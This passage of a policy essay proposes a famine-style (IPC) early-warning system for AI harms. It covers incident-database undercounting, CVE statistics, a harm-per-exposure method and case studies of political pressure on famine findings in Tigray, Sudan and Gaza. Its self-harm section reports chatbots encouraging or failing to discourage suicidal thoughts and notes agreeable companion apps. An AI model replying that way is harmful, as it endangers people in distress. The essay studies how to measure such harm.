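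For most kinds of harm, the database probably records only a small share of cases. Someone must first detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it and make a record that survives. The record must then reach someone who reports it, and the database must pick up the report and judge it relevant. Losses compound across these six steps. For example, if 70 percent of cases passed each step (an invented figure), only about 12 percent would reach the database.

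Some harms are also much more likely than others to be recorded. A shocking reply from an American chatbot has a good chance of being recorded if it spreads on social media and the company has to respond. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes is very unlikely to be recorded in a country where few people speak English. No single applicant can see the pattern, and probably none can afford to pursue it.

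The habits of a few people can also affect the count. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions, or 84 percent. If some of the busiest contributors lost interest, the count might fall even if AI harm had not.

### A surge in software flaws

The number of recorded software flaws more than doubled in 2026, largely because people became better at finding them. Security researchers number publicly disclosed flaws in a shared list called CVE. VulnCheck, a security company, counted 100,222 new entries by 13 November (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Another tracker had 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to searches of code with AI. At Microsoft alone, monthly disclosures rose from an average of about 100 before June to 1,415 in October (Dontje, 2026, *There's only so much code*).

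Changes in record-keeping added to the total. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) mentions that organisations cleared backlogs of flaws that had no CVE number, and that many open-source projects were getting sustained scrutiny for the first time. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, adds that more organisations can now issue CVE numbers.

The number of flaws that attackers have used is a better guide to danger than the number published. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that published flaws rose by 45 percent between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while additions to VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws rose by 10 percent, to 495. Those additions equalled 1.4 percent of the number of newly published flaws, down from 2.7 percent in late 2023. VulnCheck still put the figure at about 1.4 percent in November. Flaws found with AI were no more likely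 to be exploited. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 that Garrity could identify, or 1.3 percent.

The 1.4 percent compares two lists that cover different flaws, since attackers often use a flaw months or years after its publication. It is therefore not the share of 2026's flaws that attackers have used. Zero Day Clock never divides one count by the other, partly because a rule that lets more organisations issue numbers for flaws increases only the count of published flaws. A steady percentage is not necessarily reassuring either, because if the total doubles and the percentage stays the same, attackers are using twice as many flaws.

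Exploitation did increase, but the size of the increase depends on the list used. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that additions to the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws rose by 37 percent over a year in which published flaws rose by 105 percent. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's analysts counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two-thirds per month. In VulnCheck's data, the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. The danger therefore grew, but apparently by much less than the number of published flaws. Security analysts can see this difference because they keep a separate list of the flaws that attackers have used, but most AI monitoring has no equivalent list.

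### How to estimate harm per use

Mengesha and colleagues offer a way to separate harm from exposure using existing public data. Their method comes from epidemiology, where researchers often have incomplete reports about a population of unknown size.

An analyst first writes a monitoring question that names the subject, the exposure, the harm and the period. For self-driving cars, the question is how many incidents with injury or property damage occur per million miles on US public roads in a calendar year. If a search of the databases finds many cases that almost fit, such as cases involving adults when the question is about teenagers, the question may be too narrow.

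The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two successive periods, using the best evidence available for each. The method has four tiers of evidence:

| Tier | Method | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the figure from an authoritative source | A regulator or registry has near-complete data |
| 2 | Combine partial sources and proxies | Several sources each cover part of the question |
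| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | No public figures support even a rough estimate |
| 4 | Abstain | The range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree |

The weaker of the two estimates determines the confidence in the result. The harm recorded in incident databases sets a minimum for the true harm. A language model searches these databases for matching cases. In a small test on two questions, it agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another.

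Dividing harm by exposure in each period shows whether the average use has become more harmful. The two trends together give one of four trajectories:

- **Escalating:** exposure and harm per exposure both rise, which calls for an urgent response.
- **Mitigating:** exposure rises but harm per exposure falls, perhaps because safeguards are working.
- **Concentrating:** exposure falls but harm per exposure rises, so fewer people face a greater danger.
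- **Receding:** both fall, and further measures may be unnecessary.

If the evidence can't establish either trend, the result is "unclassifiable".

Rough estimates can easily put a harm in the wrong category, so the researchers added a simulation. The analyst gives each of the four estimates an uncertainty factor, *u*. If the estimate is 4 million and *u* is 2, the true value has a 95 percent chance of lying between 2 million and 8 million. The simulation draws possible values from a log-normal distribution:

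value = estimate × e^(σz), where σ = ln(u) / 1.96

Here *z* is a random number from the standard bell curve. The resulting distribution suits quantities that can't be negative and whose estimates might be off by a multiple, since it treats half the estimate as being as likely as double. A computer draws all four values many times and classifies each set. A set counts as unclassifiable if either trend changes by less than about 5 percent.

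The last step lowers the total probability of the four trajectories when the draws disagree about a trend's direction. For each of the two trends, the program calculates the difference between the share of draws in which it rises and the share in which it falls. It multiplies the two differences to get the total probability that the four trajectories can share. If exposure rose in 51 percent of draws and fell in 49 percent, the difference would be only 2 points, and nearly all the probability would go to "unclassifiable".

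### Chatbots and self-harm

The researchers' main case is about US conversations in which people sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked in how many of these conversations the chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage such thoughts or acts in 2024 and in 2025.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated that about 34 million Americans used chatbots weekly in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. No source gave these figures, so they calculated them from ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of chatbot traffic and the share of its users in the United States. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that share to every chatbot and every month.

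OpenAI had also published results from tests that graded its models' replies in difficult conversations of this kind. The researchers used these results to estimate that about 60 percent of replies were undesirable until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October. They assumed that other companies' chatbots performed the same way.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
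| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | About 4 million | About 12 million | Three times as many |
| Conversations with an undesirable reply (harm) | About 2.4 million | About 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Harm per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | Down by almost half |

The trajectory is therefore Mitigating, with medium confidence. The researchers used an uncertainty factor of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, and the simulation gave Mitigating 58.6 percent, Unclassifiable 31.6 percent and Escalating 9.8 percent. The Unclassifiable share is large mostly because of the penalty for disagreement. Harm per conversation falls in roughly 82 percent of draws and rises in 14 percent. Because exposure rises in nearly every draw, the difference of about 68 points is also roughly the combined share of the four trajectories.

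The raw counts in the incident databases show a very different trend. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, and the model's count of harmed people or conversations rose from 2 to at least 10,014. Nearly all of that increase came from two entries that described a general pattern rather than an individual case. The OECD's monitor had eight matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Someone relying on either database's raw count would have concluded that chatbots were rapidly becoming more dangerous to people in distress.

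The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation is plausible but depends heavily on OpenAI's grading of its own models. In the estimates, the share of undesirable replies stays constant for 19 months, then drops when GPT-5 replaces the older model in August 2025. The whole improvement therefore comes from one company's test results, which the researchers extended to its competitors. Those competitors include AI companion apps, which are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users. Most of the widely reported suicides in which people blame a chatbot involved teenagers. Google, whose Gemini was the second most used chatbot, had released no comparable figures by May 2026.

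The totals are less certain than the trend. OpenAI tested its models on "challenging" conversations, so its figures may overstate how often a chatbot replied badly in ordinary ones. In that case, both 2.4 million and 4 million would be too high. The simulation may also overstate the uncertainty in harm divided by exposure, because it draws the two separately, as if their errors were unrelated. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad replies, so an error in the number of users would cancel out in the division.

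An undesirable reply also does not always cause harm, since some people will ignore it and others may already be getting help elsewhere. A severity phase for psychological harm would depend on what happened to people afterwards, which this method does not measure. Even if the average conversation became safer, about 1.6 million more conversations contained an undesirable reply in 2025 than in 2024, and a health service planning its crisis lines would find that number more useful than the label "Mitigating".

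### When the evidence is too weak

Mengesha and colleagues abstained in three of their other cases. One was about breaches at large financial firms after AI-enabled cyberattacks. In data from the telecoms company Verizon, breaches at such firms fell from 117 to 50 from one year to the next, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall probably reflects changes in which organisations contributed data. Exposure was also hard to estimate, because firms usually deal with failed attacks privately. In the second year, about 96 percent of the recorded incidents at large firms were breaches, so most failed attacks are almost certainly missing from the data.

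The researchers could not classify wrongful arrests after mistaken face matches either. Campaigners had documented about two a year, but state and local police, who carry out most face-recognition searches, publish no complete count of those searches. For investment scams that use deepfakes, the researchers thought that both harm and exposure had risen but could not tell which had risen faster.

These results are the nearest AI equivalent to the IPC's grey areas. In both systems, analysts may decline to give a grade, and missing data do not count as evidence that there is no problem. The IPC's rules are stricter, specifying how many pieces of evidence analysts need and of what quality. The AI method leaves more to analysts, who choose the uncertainty factors without a formula.

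The simulation also uses "unclassifiable" both for harms that nobody has measured and for well-measured harms that have stayed the same. The IPC would keep these apart, since an area with good surveys and no change since last year would keep its phase. An AI version should have a separate label for "no clear change", so that officials don't commission new research on something they already understand.

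The IPC's one-star level would also suit harms where the evidence supports a rough judgement but not a count. An AI body could then report that older people were in Phase 3 for fraud without estimating how many had lost their savings. Even so, much of a first AI map would be grey, and some readers would take grey to mean safe. The map would be more useful if each grey area had a note identifying the missing figure and who holds it.

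### The missing-baseline objection

Critics of a famine-style warning system for AI could argue that it cannot work because there is no baseline for AI harms. An early warning system is supposed to detect abnormal levels of harm. If nobody knows the normal level, and the technology changes every few months, analysts might raise the alarm at every burst of publicity and miss slow changes.

This objection applies less to the phases than to warnings about change. IPC phases describe absolute conditions, so a household with almost nothing to eat is in Phase 5 even if it was equally hungry last year. Similarly, analysts could classify fraud from a single good survey of how many people had lost their savings or their homes. They would need earlier data only to say whether things were getting worse.

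Governments recorded fraud, road crashes and suicides long before chatbots, and analysts could use those records as a baseline if they graded harm regardless of its cause. But a change in AI's contribution can easily go unnoticed in such records. The FBI's complaint centre received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025, of which about 4,400 mentioned AI. If the AI-related complaints had doubled, the total would have risen by only 6 percent. That increase would have been hard to see, because the total rose by about 50 percent in a year.

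Mengesha and colleagues reply that trends can be reliable even when totals are not. If a source misses 95 percent of cases in both years, the ratio between the years is still correct. But this works only while the bias stays the same, and press interest in AI has varied. The FBI's count of complaints mentioning AI also has no earlier figure for comparison, because its 2025 report was the first with a section on AI. A body that wanted to rely on trends would have to keep its definitions and methods fixed for several years, or measure one period with both the old and new methods whenever it made a change.

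The objection is strongest for harms that have no earlier equivalent, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Researchers have measured loneliness for decades, but it isn't the same as dependence. For these harms the first survey has to serve as the baseline, and analysts can't report a change until they have a second. The IPC's quicker baselines, from about 30 interviews, suggest that the first survey need not be elaborate. Researchers would need to repeat it often, though, and early comparisons would deserve no more than one star.

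### Where denominators already exist

Self-driving cars have the best data of the cases Mengesha and colleagues examined. American companies must report certain crashes to the road safety regulator, which recorded 537 relevant incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Estimated distance driven rose from 57 million miles to 187 million, so the incident rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The simulation gave Mitigating a 91 percent probability.

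The mileage figure is the weaker part of the calculation. The researchers scaled up figures from Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry, 49 and 68 percent. Using 49 percent alone would give a 2025 rate of about 4.4, and using 68 percent would give about 7.5. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the conclusion holds. Regulators could remove the doubt by requiring operators to report mileage along with crashes. A full assessment would also subtract the crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

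The share of adults who suffer fraud can be estimated, because the census provides the denominator and a random survey can find victims who never complained to anyone. Complaint counts are a poor substitute for such a survey. In surveys from 2005 to 2017, only about 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private American organisation that handles consumer complaints. If that share rose to 7.2 percent, complaints would increase by half even if the number of victims stayed the same. That would be enough to explain the whole increase in investment fraud complaints between 2024 and 2025.

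The adult population is a less useful denominator for showing whether scams are becoming more effective, because it barely changes from year to year while the number of attempts may multiply. Assigning a severity phase requires the share of people harmed, which a survey can provide. But a regulator who wants to know whether AI tools are becoming more dangerous needs the harm per attempt or per use, and much of that information is privately held.

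| Harm | Usable now | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes of self-driving cars | Crash reports, estimated mileage | Mileage by company and month |
| Fraud of all kinds | Census figures, surveys of victims, complaints | Number of attempts, and how many used AI |
| Harmful chatbot replies | User estimates, OpenAI's percentages | Comparable figures from other companies |
| Wrongful arrests after face searches | Documented cases | Searches by state and local police, and the arrests that followed |
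| AI-enabled attacks on financial firms | Reported breaches | Failed attacks, and how many used AI |

Judging by the self-harm case, chatbot developers would have to publish monthly counts for each country of both users and relevant conversations, because one person may have several conversations. They would also have to grade every version of a model in the same way, including versions already in use, and publish the actual percentages. Figures for teenagers and for companion apps should be separate. OpenAI warns that when an event is rare, small differences in measurement can greatly alter the reported number, so the companies would also have to agree on a method.

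The companies could do all of this without publishing anyone's conversations. Their logs provide the sampling frame that outsiders lack, and an auditor with access could use it. If a third of replies in such conversations were undesirable, then by the IPC's formula a simple random sample of about 240 conversations would measure that share to within five percentage points, with 90 percent confidence. The auditor would first have to find the relevant conversations among all the others, and the sample would omit any that the company's filters missed.

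The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their products perform after release, and its code of practice for general-purpose models has a similar provision. Neither specifies a method of analysis. If regulators added one, with a standard denominator for each harm, different companies' figures would become comparable. Publishing the totals would let outside analysts calculate the rates.

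## Working groups, consensus and political pressure

Two analysts with the same figures can choose different phases because they have to weigh conflicting evidence. Some analysts also work for institutions that would prefer a particular answer. The IPC deals with both problems by asking the institutions to agree before anyone publishes. Agreement has been hardest to reach where the government hosting the analysis was at war in the areas that were going hungry.

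### From invitation to release

A technical working group plans its analyses a year at a time, around harvests and the dates when donors and ministries make decisions. The chair is a senior officer, from the government where feasible, and the co-chair must come from another IPC partner organisation. For each analysis, the group invites a larger team and, under the IPC manual, enters every name in a matrix. The five columns are for types of organisation: national government, local civil society and business, technical agencies and universities, international charities, and UN agencies. The rows are for fields such as nutrition, markets, livestock, statistics and conflict. One person may fill several cells, and an empty row shows which expertise the team still lacks.

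Most of the team should have trained in the method and passed the IPC's test beforehand. Members spend between a week and a few months gathering the evidence, scoring its reliability and entering it in worksheets. They then meet for a workshop of about a week. Subgroups can draft the phases and population figures for different areas and present them to everyone else, a step called vetting. If a subgroup has treated livestock sales as a sign of distress, a livestock specialist might point out that herders always sell animals in that month.

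Before an IPC analysis begins, the participants decide whether consensus will require full agreement or only a majority, and how they will record dissent. An organisation that still disagrees can have its minority view documented and passed on to decision-makers. If the dispute is about Phase 4, either side can ask for an external quality review. Officers from the IPC's secretariat, the Global Support Unit, then check the worksheets remotely over three to five days, if possible with colleagues from partner organisations that took no part in the analysis.

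Before publication, the group shows its results to senior officials, who may spot mistakes and are more likely to accept findings they have already discussed. The group may reopen the analysis afterwards if the evidence justifies it. The risk is that an official who dislikes the result could press the group to change it before publication. Publication should follow within 15 days of the end of the analysis, and the whole cycle, excluding planning, usually takes one to three months.

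### What the Famine Review Committee adds

A possible famine classification needs a further check before release. The Famine Review Committee consists of four to six independent experts with no stake in the result. IPC (2024) lists four ways in which a review can begin:

- the working group concludes that at least one area is in famine;
- its members cannot agree on whether there is a famine;
- the Global Support Unit is concerned about famine conditions;
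- one of the IPC's global partners formally asks for a review.

The last two matter most when a government controls the working group, because they let outsiders start a review without its consent. Technical experts first screen the group's analysis and identify the main problems. The committee then examines all available evidence, decides whether a famine classification is plausible and publishes its reasons. If the evidence falls short of the usual minimum, the committee can still support a lower-grade classification after consulting the working group.

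The committee makes its own judgment about what it receives. *Contemporary Famines and Near-Famines* (World Peace Foundation, 2025) includes a table of the committee's cases, with three findings about Unity State, South Sudan. The committee found a risk of famine there in February 2016, some people in Phase 5 in May 2016, and famine in two counties in early 2017.

The committee judges whether the evidence supports a famine classification and leaves the formal declaration to governments or international agencies. An AI review committee could do the same, judging whether the evidence supports the most severe phase and leaving officials to announce an emergency.

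### What agreement buys and what it costs

Nicholas Haan, who led the work on the first IPC manual, defends local involvement based on his experience in Somalia. In *An elaborate global system exists to prevent famine. It's failing*, Masri, Nelson and colleagues (2024) report his account of 2004, when aid workers there could not agree on who needed food most and one man fired at them over his clan's share. Local people helped gather the evidence for the new classification, and Haan believes this made them more willing to accept hard decisions about where aid should go.

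Agreement among rivals also protects a finding from the charge that one agency exaggerated it to raise money. The IPC has about 60 paid staff and an annual budget of $8.5 million, so it depends on hundreds of analysts lent by governments and aid organisations. These lenders are more likely to provide staff and share data if they have a say in the result.

Requiring consensus also lets an organisation delay the result by withholding its agreement. Analysts who want to finish may settle for the mildest phase that everyone can accept, though only a comparison with outside data could show whether consensus lowers the estimates. A host government has more leverage, since it often controls travel permits and some of the data. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former head of US foreign disaster assistance, told Masri and colleagues that the arrangement inadvertently "gives a veto to any belligerent party" that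 opposes a famine finding.

A host may also want a worse result than the evidence supports. In northern Yemen in 2023, the Houthi authorities chose people to collect survey data. Members of the UN and IPC teams said the authorities also pressed analysts to report food emergencies in towns where people could get food, which the Houthis deny. IPC reviewers concluded that the data overstated hunger. The IPC did not publish the Houthi-led analysis, and it withheld its own for fear of reprisals. Moving every disputed phase upwards to correct for political pressure would therefore be a mistake.

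### Tigray, 2021: publishing without the host

In mid-2021 the Ethiopian government was fighting regional forces in Tigray, in the country's north. According to the IPC's *5.5 million people in Tigray and neighbouring zones of Afar and Amhara* (2021), 353,000 people were in Phase 5 that May and June, more than anywhere since the Somali famine of 2011. They did not exceed 10 percent of any area's population, so the analysts did not classify a famine, but they warned of one if the fighting spread and aid failed to arrive. The first page carries a disclaimer that the Ethiopian government had not endorsed the report.

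The New Arab's *Some 350,000 people in Tigray region in famine conditions* reports that the Ethiopian government objected to the survey methods, a lack of transparency and too little consultation. The first objection had some basis. The analysts relied mainly on telephone interviews and on what newly displaced people said about the places they had fled, and they acknowledged that the second survey was not statistically representative. But households with a working phone in a war zone are probably better off than their neighbours, so the telephone survey may well have understated the hunger. The weak data justified caution about the exact number, but gave much less reason to doubt that hundreds of thousands of people were in extreme need.

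The IPC's decision to publish kept the finding from being lost, but it had serious consequences. The Ethiopian government later expelled seven senior UN officials and blocked the IPC from working in the country. When Masri and colleagues wrote in December 2024, the IPC had done no further analysis there, although talks about a return had begun.

Analysts who publish over a host government's objections may lose the access they need for many later warnings. But if they withhold their most serious finding to keep that access, the system fails when people most need it. Publishing seems the better choice, but analysts who have worked in a country for years have strong reasons to look for milder wording.

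### Sudan, 2024: seven months for one camp

The delay was the main problem in Zamzam, a camp in Sudan that sheltered about half a million displaced people. In January 2024 the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières measured the upper arms of 659 children there and found almost 25 percent acutely malnourished. The famine threshold for that measure is 15 percent. The survey took place soon after the harvest, when children should have been at their healthiest.

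According to Reuters' *A Fatal Delay*, the IPC announced in March that it lacked the data to update its classification of Sudan. The government, which was at war with a paramilitary force, headed the working group and refused to accept the charity's survey. The group missed its own deadline in May. In June it named Zamzam as one of 14 areas at risk of famine, without mentioning the survey. A finding of "risk" does not trigger a famine review, so the process could have stopped there.

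FEWS NET, however, had done its own analysis and concluded that Zamzam was already in famine. It asked for a review on the day the June report appeared. The committee considered both analyses, as the IPC's *Famine in Sudan* records, and confirmed the famine on 1 August, nearly seven months after the charity's survey. It judged the survey statistically valid and also used Reuters' count of new graves in satellite images.

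The war caused part of the delay by making travel dangerous and cutting off telephones. The government also had a military reason to resist a famine finding, which would have increased pressure to open a border crossing through which it feared weapons could reach its enemy. When the agriculture minister raised such concerns, the IPC's manager correctly replied that they had no place in a famine review, but the minister's government was still in charge of the working group.

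In November 2024 the IPC changed its rules to require its own experts to take over a government-led analysis within two weeks if the evidence points to famine and there are exceptional circumstances such as interference or delay. The Sudanese government had already temporarily halted that autumn's analysis. After work resumed, the working group again stopped short of finding famine, and the Famine Review Committee found that it had left out important malnutrition data, according to Reuters' *Global hunger monitor says famine in war-torn Sudan is spreading*.

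Sudan suspended its participation in the IPC on 23 December, the day before the IPC was due to report famine in five areas. In a letter described in Reuters' *Sudan drops out of hunger-monitor system on eve of famine report* (2024), a government minister complained that the report lacked recent malnutrition data and said the harvest had been good. According to The New Arab's *Sudan government rejects UN-backed famine declaration*, the foreign ministry added that the IPC had not consulted its technical team on the final version.

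Up-to-date data were indeed scarce. But a government that obstructs surveys helps create the gaps it then complains about, so analysts should be slow to treat such gaps as a reason to assign a milder phase. The government also withdrew too late to stop the report. Its real power had been to delay, and the committee limited that power only because another organisation had asked for a review.

### FEWS NET and its funder

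FEWS NET could break the deadlock over Zamzam because it did not need the Sudanese government's agreement. But it depended on the US government, which became a problem five months later. In November 2024, FEWS NET's *Famine (IPC Phase 5) will likely occur in North Gaza* (2024) estimated that an Israeli offensive had cut 75,000 to 95,000 people off from food supplies for at least 40 days. A second alert, on 23 December, projected that if supplies remained cut off, deaths from hunger and disease would most likely pass the famine threshold between January and March.

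The American ambassador to Israel, Jack Lew, publicly called the alert "irresponsible", as Israel Hayom's *‘Irresponsible’: US Ambassador Lew slams agency’s Gaza famine report* (2024) reports. Lew mainly objected that many of the 65,000 to 75,000 people FEWS NET counted in the area might have left. FEWS NET had written that its assessment would hold even if only 10,000 remained, the smallest population the IPC allows analysts to classify in famine.

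The US Agency for International Development (USAID), which paid for FEWS NET, said it had pointed out discrepancies in the data before publication and that FEWS NET had not resolved them. According to PBS's *Aid groups concerned after U.S. says it pushed retraction of famine warning*, USAID then asked for a retraction, and FEWS NET withdrew the alert.

Any reviewer might fairly have raised the question about population, since a death rate depends on how many people are still there. But USAID could also end FEWS NET's funding, and it belonged to a government that was Israel's main arms supplier. Under the IPC's rules on dissent, USAID's objection could have appeared beside the alert so that readers could judge. The retraction left readers without either the alert or the objection. Later events can't show who was right, because a ceasefire in January let in more food, and the famine that the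 committee found in Gaza in August 2025 followed a different blockade.

In January 2025 a new US administration froze foreign aid. FEWS NET stopped work and its website went offline, and it resumed part of its output only around the middle of the year. The freeze stopped its reporting without anyone having to dispute its findings. The IPC, which several governments fund, kept publishing, although it had lost one of its most productive partners. A second, independent analyst is valuable, as Zamzam showed, but it should not rely on one government for all its funding.

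### Who would sit on an AI working group

What follows is a design for illustration. For fraud, the natural unit is a national working group, because police, banks and courts keep their records by country. For cyberattacks by AI agents or loss of control, a few companies supply models to the whole world, so an international group would make more sense. Either group could fill in a matrix like the IPC's, with a further column for each member's interest in the answer:

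| Member | What it would contribute | Its interest in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety institute | Tests of models and safeguards | May need developers' goodwill to get access |
| Regulator | Legal power to demand records | High harm may suggest that it failed |
| Developers | Usage figures, logs, internal tests | Sales, reputation and legal liability |
| Incident database | Documented cases, knowledge of reporting gaps | Serious findings attract attention and funding |
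| Insurers | Claims and the size of losses | Can justify higher premiums or exclusions |
| Domain experts, such as fraud investigators or psychiatrists | Knowledge of what the harm does to people | May want more money for their own services |
| Statistics office | Surveys and safe handling of confidential data | Little direct interest |

Only the statistics office in the table is close to neutral, and a group made up only of neutral people would know very little. The matrix would at least let readers see whether the members' interests all favoured the same conclusion. In a fraud group, for instance, banks and developers might both prefer to blame careless customers, and a consumer organisation would help balance them.

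A national statistics office would probably be the best host. It already runs large surveys, keeps individual answers confidential and publishes figures even when ministers dislike them. Few of its staff know much about AI, so the safety institute could provide the co-chair, following the IPC's rule that two organisations share the leadership. A ministry that is trying to attract AI companies should not be the host because it would have a stake in the result, as a government at war would if it led a famine analysis.

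### Data without a veto

The IPC gives governments a central place partly because relief depends on their cooperation. That argument is weaker for AI developers. They would have to carry out many of the remedies, but a regulator can order a company to change a product, whereas the IPC cannot order a government to open a road. Developers could therefore supply evidence without helping to choose the phase. One possible procedure, with invented time limits, has six steps:

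1. The group decides which figures it needs, and in what form, before the period it will assess.
2. Each developer delivers its figures by a fixed date, and an auditor checks a sample against the company's logs.
3. The developers' engineers attend the first two days of the workshop to explain the data and answer questions.
4. The other members choose the phase without them.
5. Developers see the draft ten days before publication and may correct factual errors if they provide evidence.
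6. A developer that still disagrees can publish a signed dissent of up to two pages with the report.

The group would also need a rule for missing data. If a developer withheld its figures, the analysts would use outside evidence, state which figures were missing and estimate how much they could change the result. If the analysts treated missing figures as a sign of low harm, the developers with the worst figures would benefit from withholding them.

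These rules would be fragile if participation were voluntary. Ethiopia and Sudan stopped cooperating after findings they disliked, and a company could do the same more easily. A legal duty to report would prevent this, at least in countries where the company does enough business to fear the penalty. Companies would reasonably object that competitors could learn from their usage figures, so the auditor might have to see each company's data separately and give the group only totals.

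Leaving developers out of the decision loses some of what their engineers know, such as why a filter missed certain conversations or why a figure jumped in March, because some of that knowledge comes out only in argument. Developers may also dismiss a result they had no part in choosing. The third and fifth steps recover some of the benefit of including them, but going further would be hard without giving companies the influence that let Sudan's government delay the finding on Zamzam.

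An AI review committee would protect against pressure on the working group. Two members from different kinds of organisation, or the secretariat, could start a review, and a warning that the most severe phase was possible would start one automatically. These rules would help prevent a case from going unreviewed, as Zamzam's nearly did. The committee would need a deadline of a few weeks, and its secretariat would need several funders who had committed money for years ahead.

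Finding committee members might be difficult because many leading AI researchers have worked for a developer, own shares in one or receive grants from one. The committee could instead draw on epidemiologists, statisticians and fraud specialists, who can judge whether evidence supports a phase without having built a model. It could also include one or two technical experts who disclose their ties to developers.

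### Which existing bodies could help

Several international bodies already do part of this work:

| Body | What it can do now | What it lacks for this role |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Maintain shared definitions and a monitor of incidents in the news | Verified cases, power to demand data, China as a member |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Test models and compare testing methods | A mandate to measure harm in populations |
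| International AI Safety Report | Bring together the research of the whole field | A way to classify current harm at short notice |
| UN scientific panel | Assess evidence with experts from every region | Data of its own, and a cycle shorter than a year |
| Paris Call | Commit companies and governments to share alerts | Deadlines, common limits and several major powers |

The OECD is the most plausible home for a secretariat. Its staff have already got governments to agree on terms, slow work that a new body would have to repeat. The safety institutes could supply technical analysts, as aid agencies lend nutritionists to the IPC, but the institutes have more experience testing what models can do than assessing harm to the public.

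The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, is a useful precedent for handling governments. Governments nominate advisers who comment on the drafts, but the independent experts who write the report decide what it contains. The General Assembly appoints the 40 members of the UN's panel to serve in a personal capacity. In that respect the panel resembles the Famine Review Committee more than a working group. The full panel would be too large and slow to settle a dispute within weeks, but a few of its members could form a standing review committee.

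The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is the newest of the five and the only one that developers signed. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the participants agree that incident reporting needs immediate results and commit to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. President Macron announced that they would also improve how they share alerts after serious incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, names six countries that signed (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, although the American treasury secretary joined the discussion.

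The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks enforcement power, which is a justified complaint for an early warning system. Without a deadline, a company can delay sharing an alert until its lawyers approve. Alerts about single incidents would also suit an event scale better than a phase table.

Even so, the signatories have accepted in principle that other companies and governments should hear about their serious incidents. Without a new treaty, they could agree on one reporting form, a time limit in days and a recipient outside the industry. If the form also included monthly usage figures, a working group could calculate incident rates for the companies that signed. It would still have to estimate the figures for Google and Meta from outside, and it would need to tell readers how much of the result depended on those estimates.

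## Projections with a stated period and stated assumptions

Conditions may have changed by the time a working group publishes the current phase, and planning relief takes even longer. Analysts therefore also project the phase for a later period, stating when the projection expires and what it assumes. Expiry dates would be even more necessary for projections of AI harm, because some of the facts behind them change within weeks.

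### What an IPC projection contains

Each projection has a start date and an end date. The IPC manual allows a period of a few weeks to a year, depending on how stable the situation is and what decision-makers need. Analysts describe the most likely course of events in that period, and the map and population figures refer only to that scenario.

Analysts must also write down their assumptions about the usual seasonal changes, any unusual shocks they think likely, and the continuing effects of past events such as a failed harvest.

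Analysts count food aid in a projection only if agencies have planned it and are likely to fund and deliver it. They read the agencies' plans and consider whether fighting, corruption or lack of access could stop the deliveries. They don't count aid that has only been requested. If they did, an appeal for food would lower the projected phase and give donors less reason to respond.

The evidence behind the current classification must be no more than 12 months old when the projection ends. A survey from March can therefore support a projection up to the following March, and a team that waits until August to use it can project only seven months ahead. Analysts also need four to six pieces of evidence about expected trends, depending on the evidence level.

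Finally, the analysts list risk factors to monitor, such as renewed fighting or flash floods, that would prompt an update. An update requires four new pieces of evidence about the causes of hunger, but not a new survey of what people eat. An update can't extend the projection's end date or serve as the basis for another projection, so analysts can't keep revising an old projection indefinitely and will eventually need new data.

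### From rainfall to hunger

FEWS NET projects eight months ahead and starts a new projection every four months. According to FEWS NET's *How We Make Projections*, full outlooks appear in February, June and October, with updates in the months between. The analysts follow eight steps:

1. Choose the area and the period.
2. Describe and classify the current situation.
3. Write assumptions about the main conditions, such as rain, prices and conflict.
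4. Work out what these would do to poor households' income.
5. Work out what they would do to the same households' sources of food.
6. Classify the households for the projection period.
7. Classify the area.
8. List events that could change the result.

Steps 4 and 5 turn a forecast about rain or prices into a forecast about people. In an example from the IPC manual, farmers depend on rain between October and December. Poor households normally grow about 55 percent of their food for the year, and earn about a fifth of their income from farm labour and from selling firewood and other bush products. Ocean temperatures suggested that the rains would be poor. Less rain would mean less planting, so households would earn less from labour and then harvest less maize. No other harvest was due from February to May, so families would run out of stored food and have to buy more with less money.

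Analysts could work most of this out before the rains ended. They could also check the rainfall forecast against actual rain long before anyone went hungry, which gave them some protection against error. Agrilinks' *Climate Services for Famine Early Warning* describes how FEWS NET does this every month. Scientists compare the draft rainfall assumptions with the latest forecasts and satellite data, and the analysts revise them. Since malnutrition and deaths lag behind poor diets, even a late projection may come in time to prevent the worst harm.

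The method works less well for shocks that the assumptions leave out. When COVID-19 lockdowns spread across East Africa in early 2020, food prices rose and trade stalled. Balashankar, Zimmer and colleagues write in *Reading between the lines* that forecasts from a few months earlier had greatly underestimated the crisis.

### Models that predict the phase

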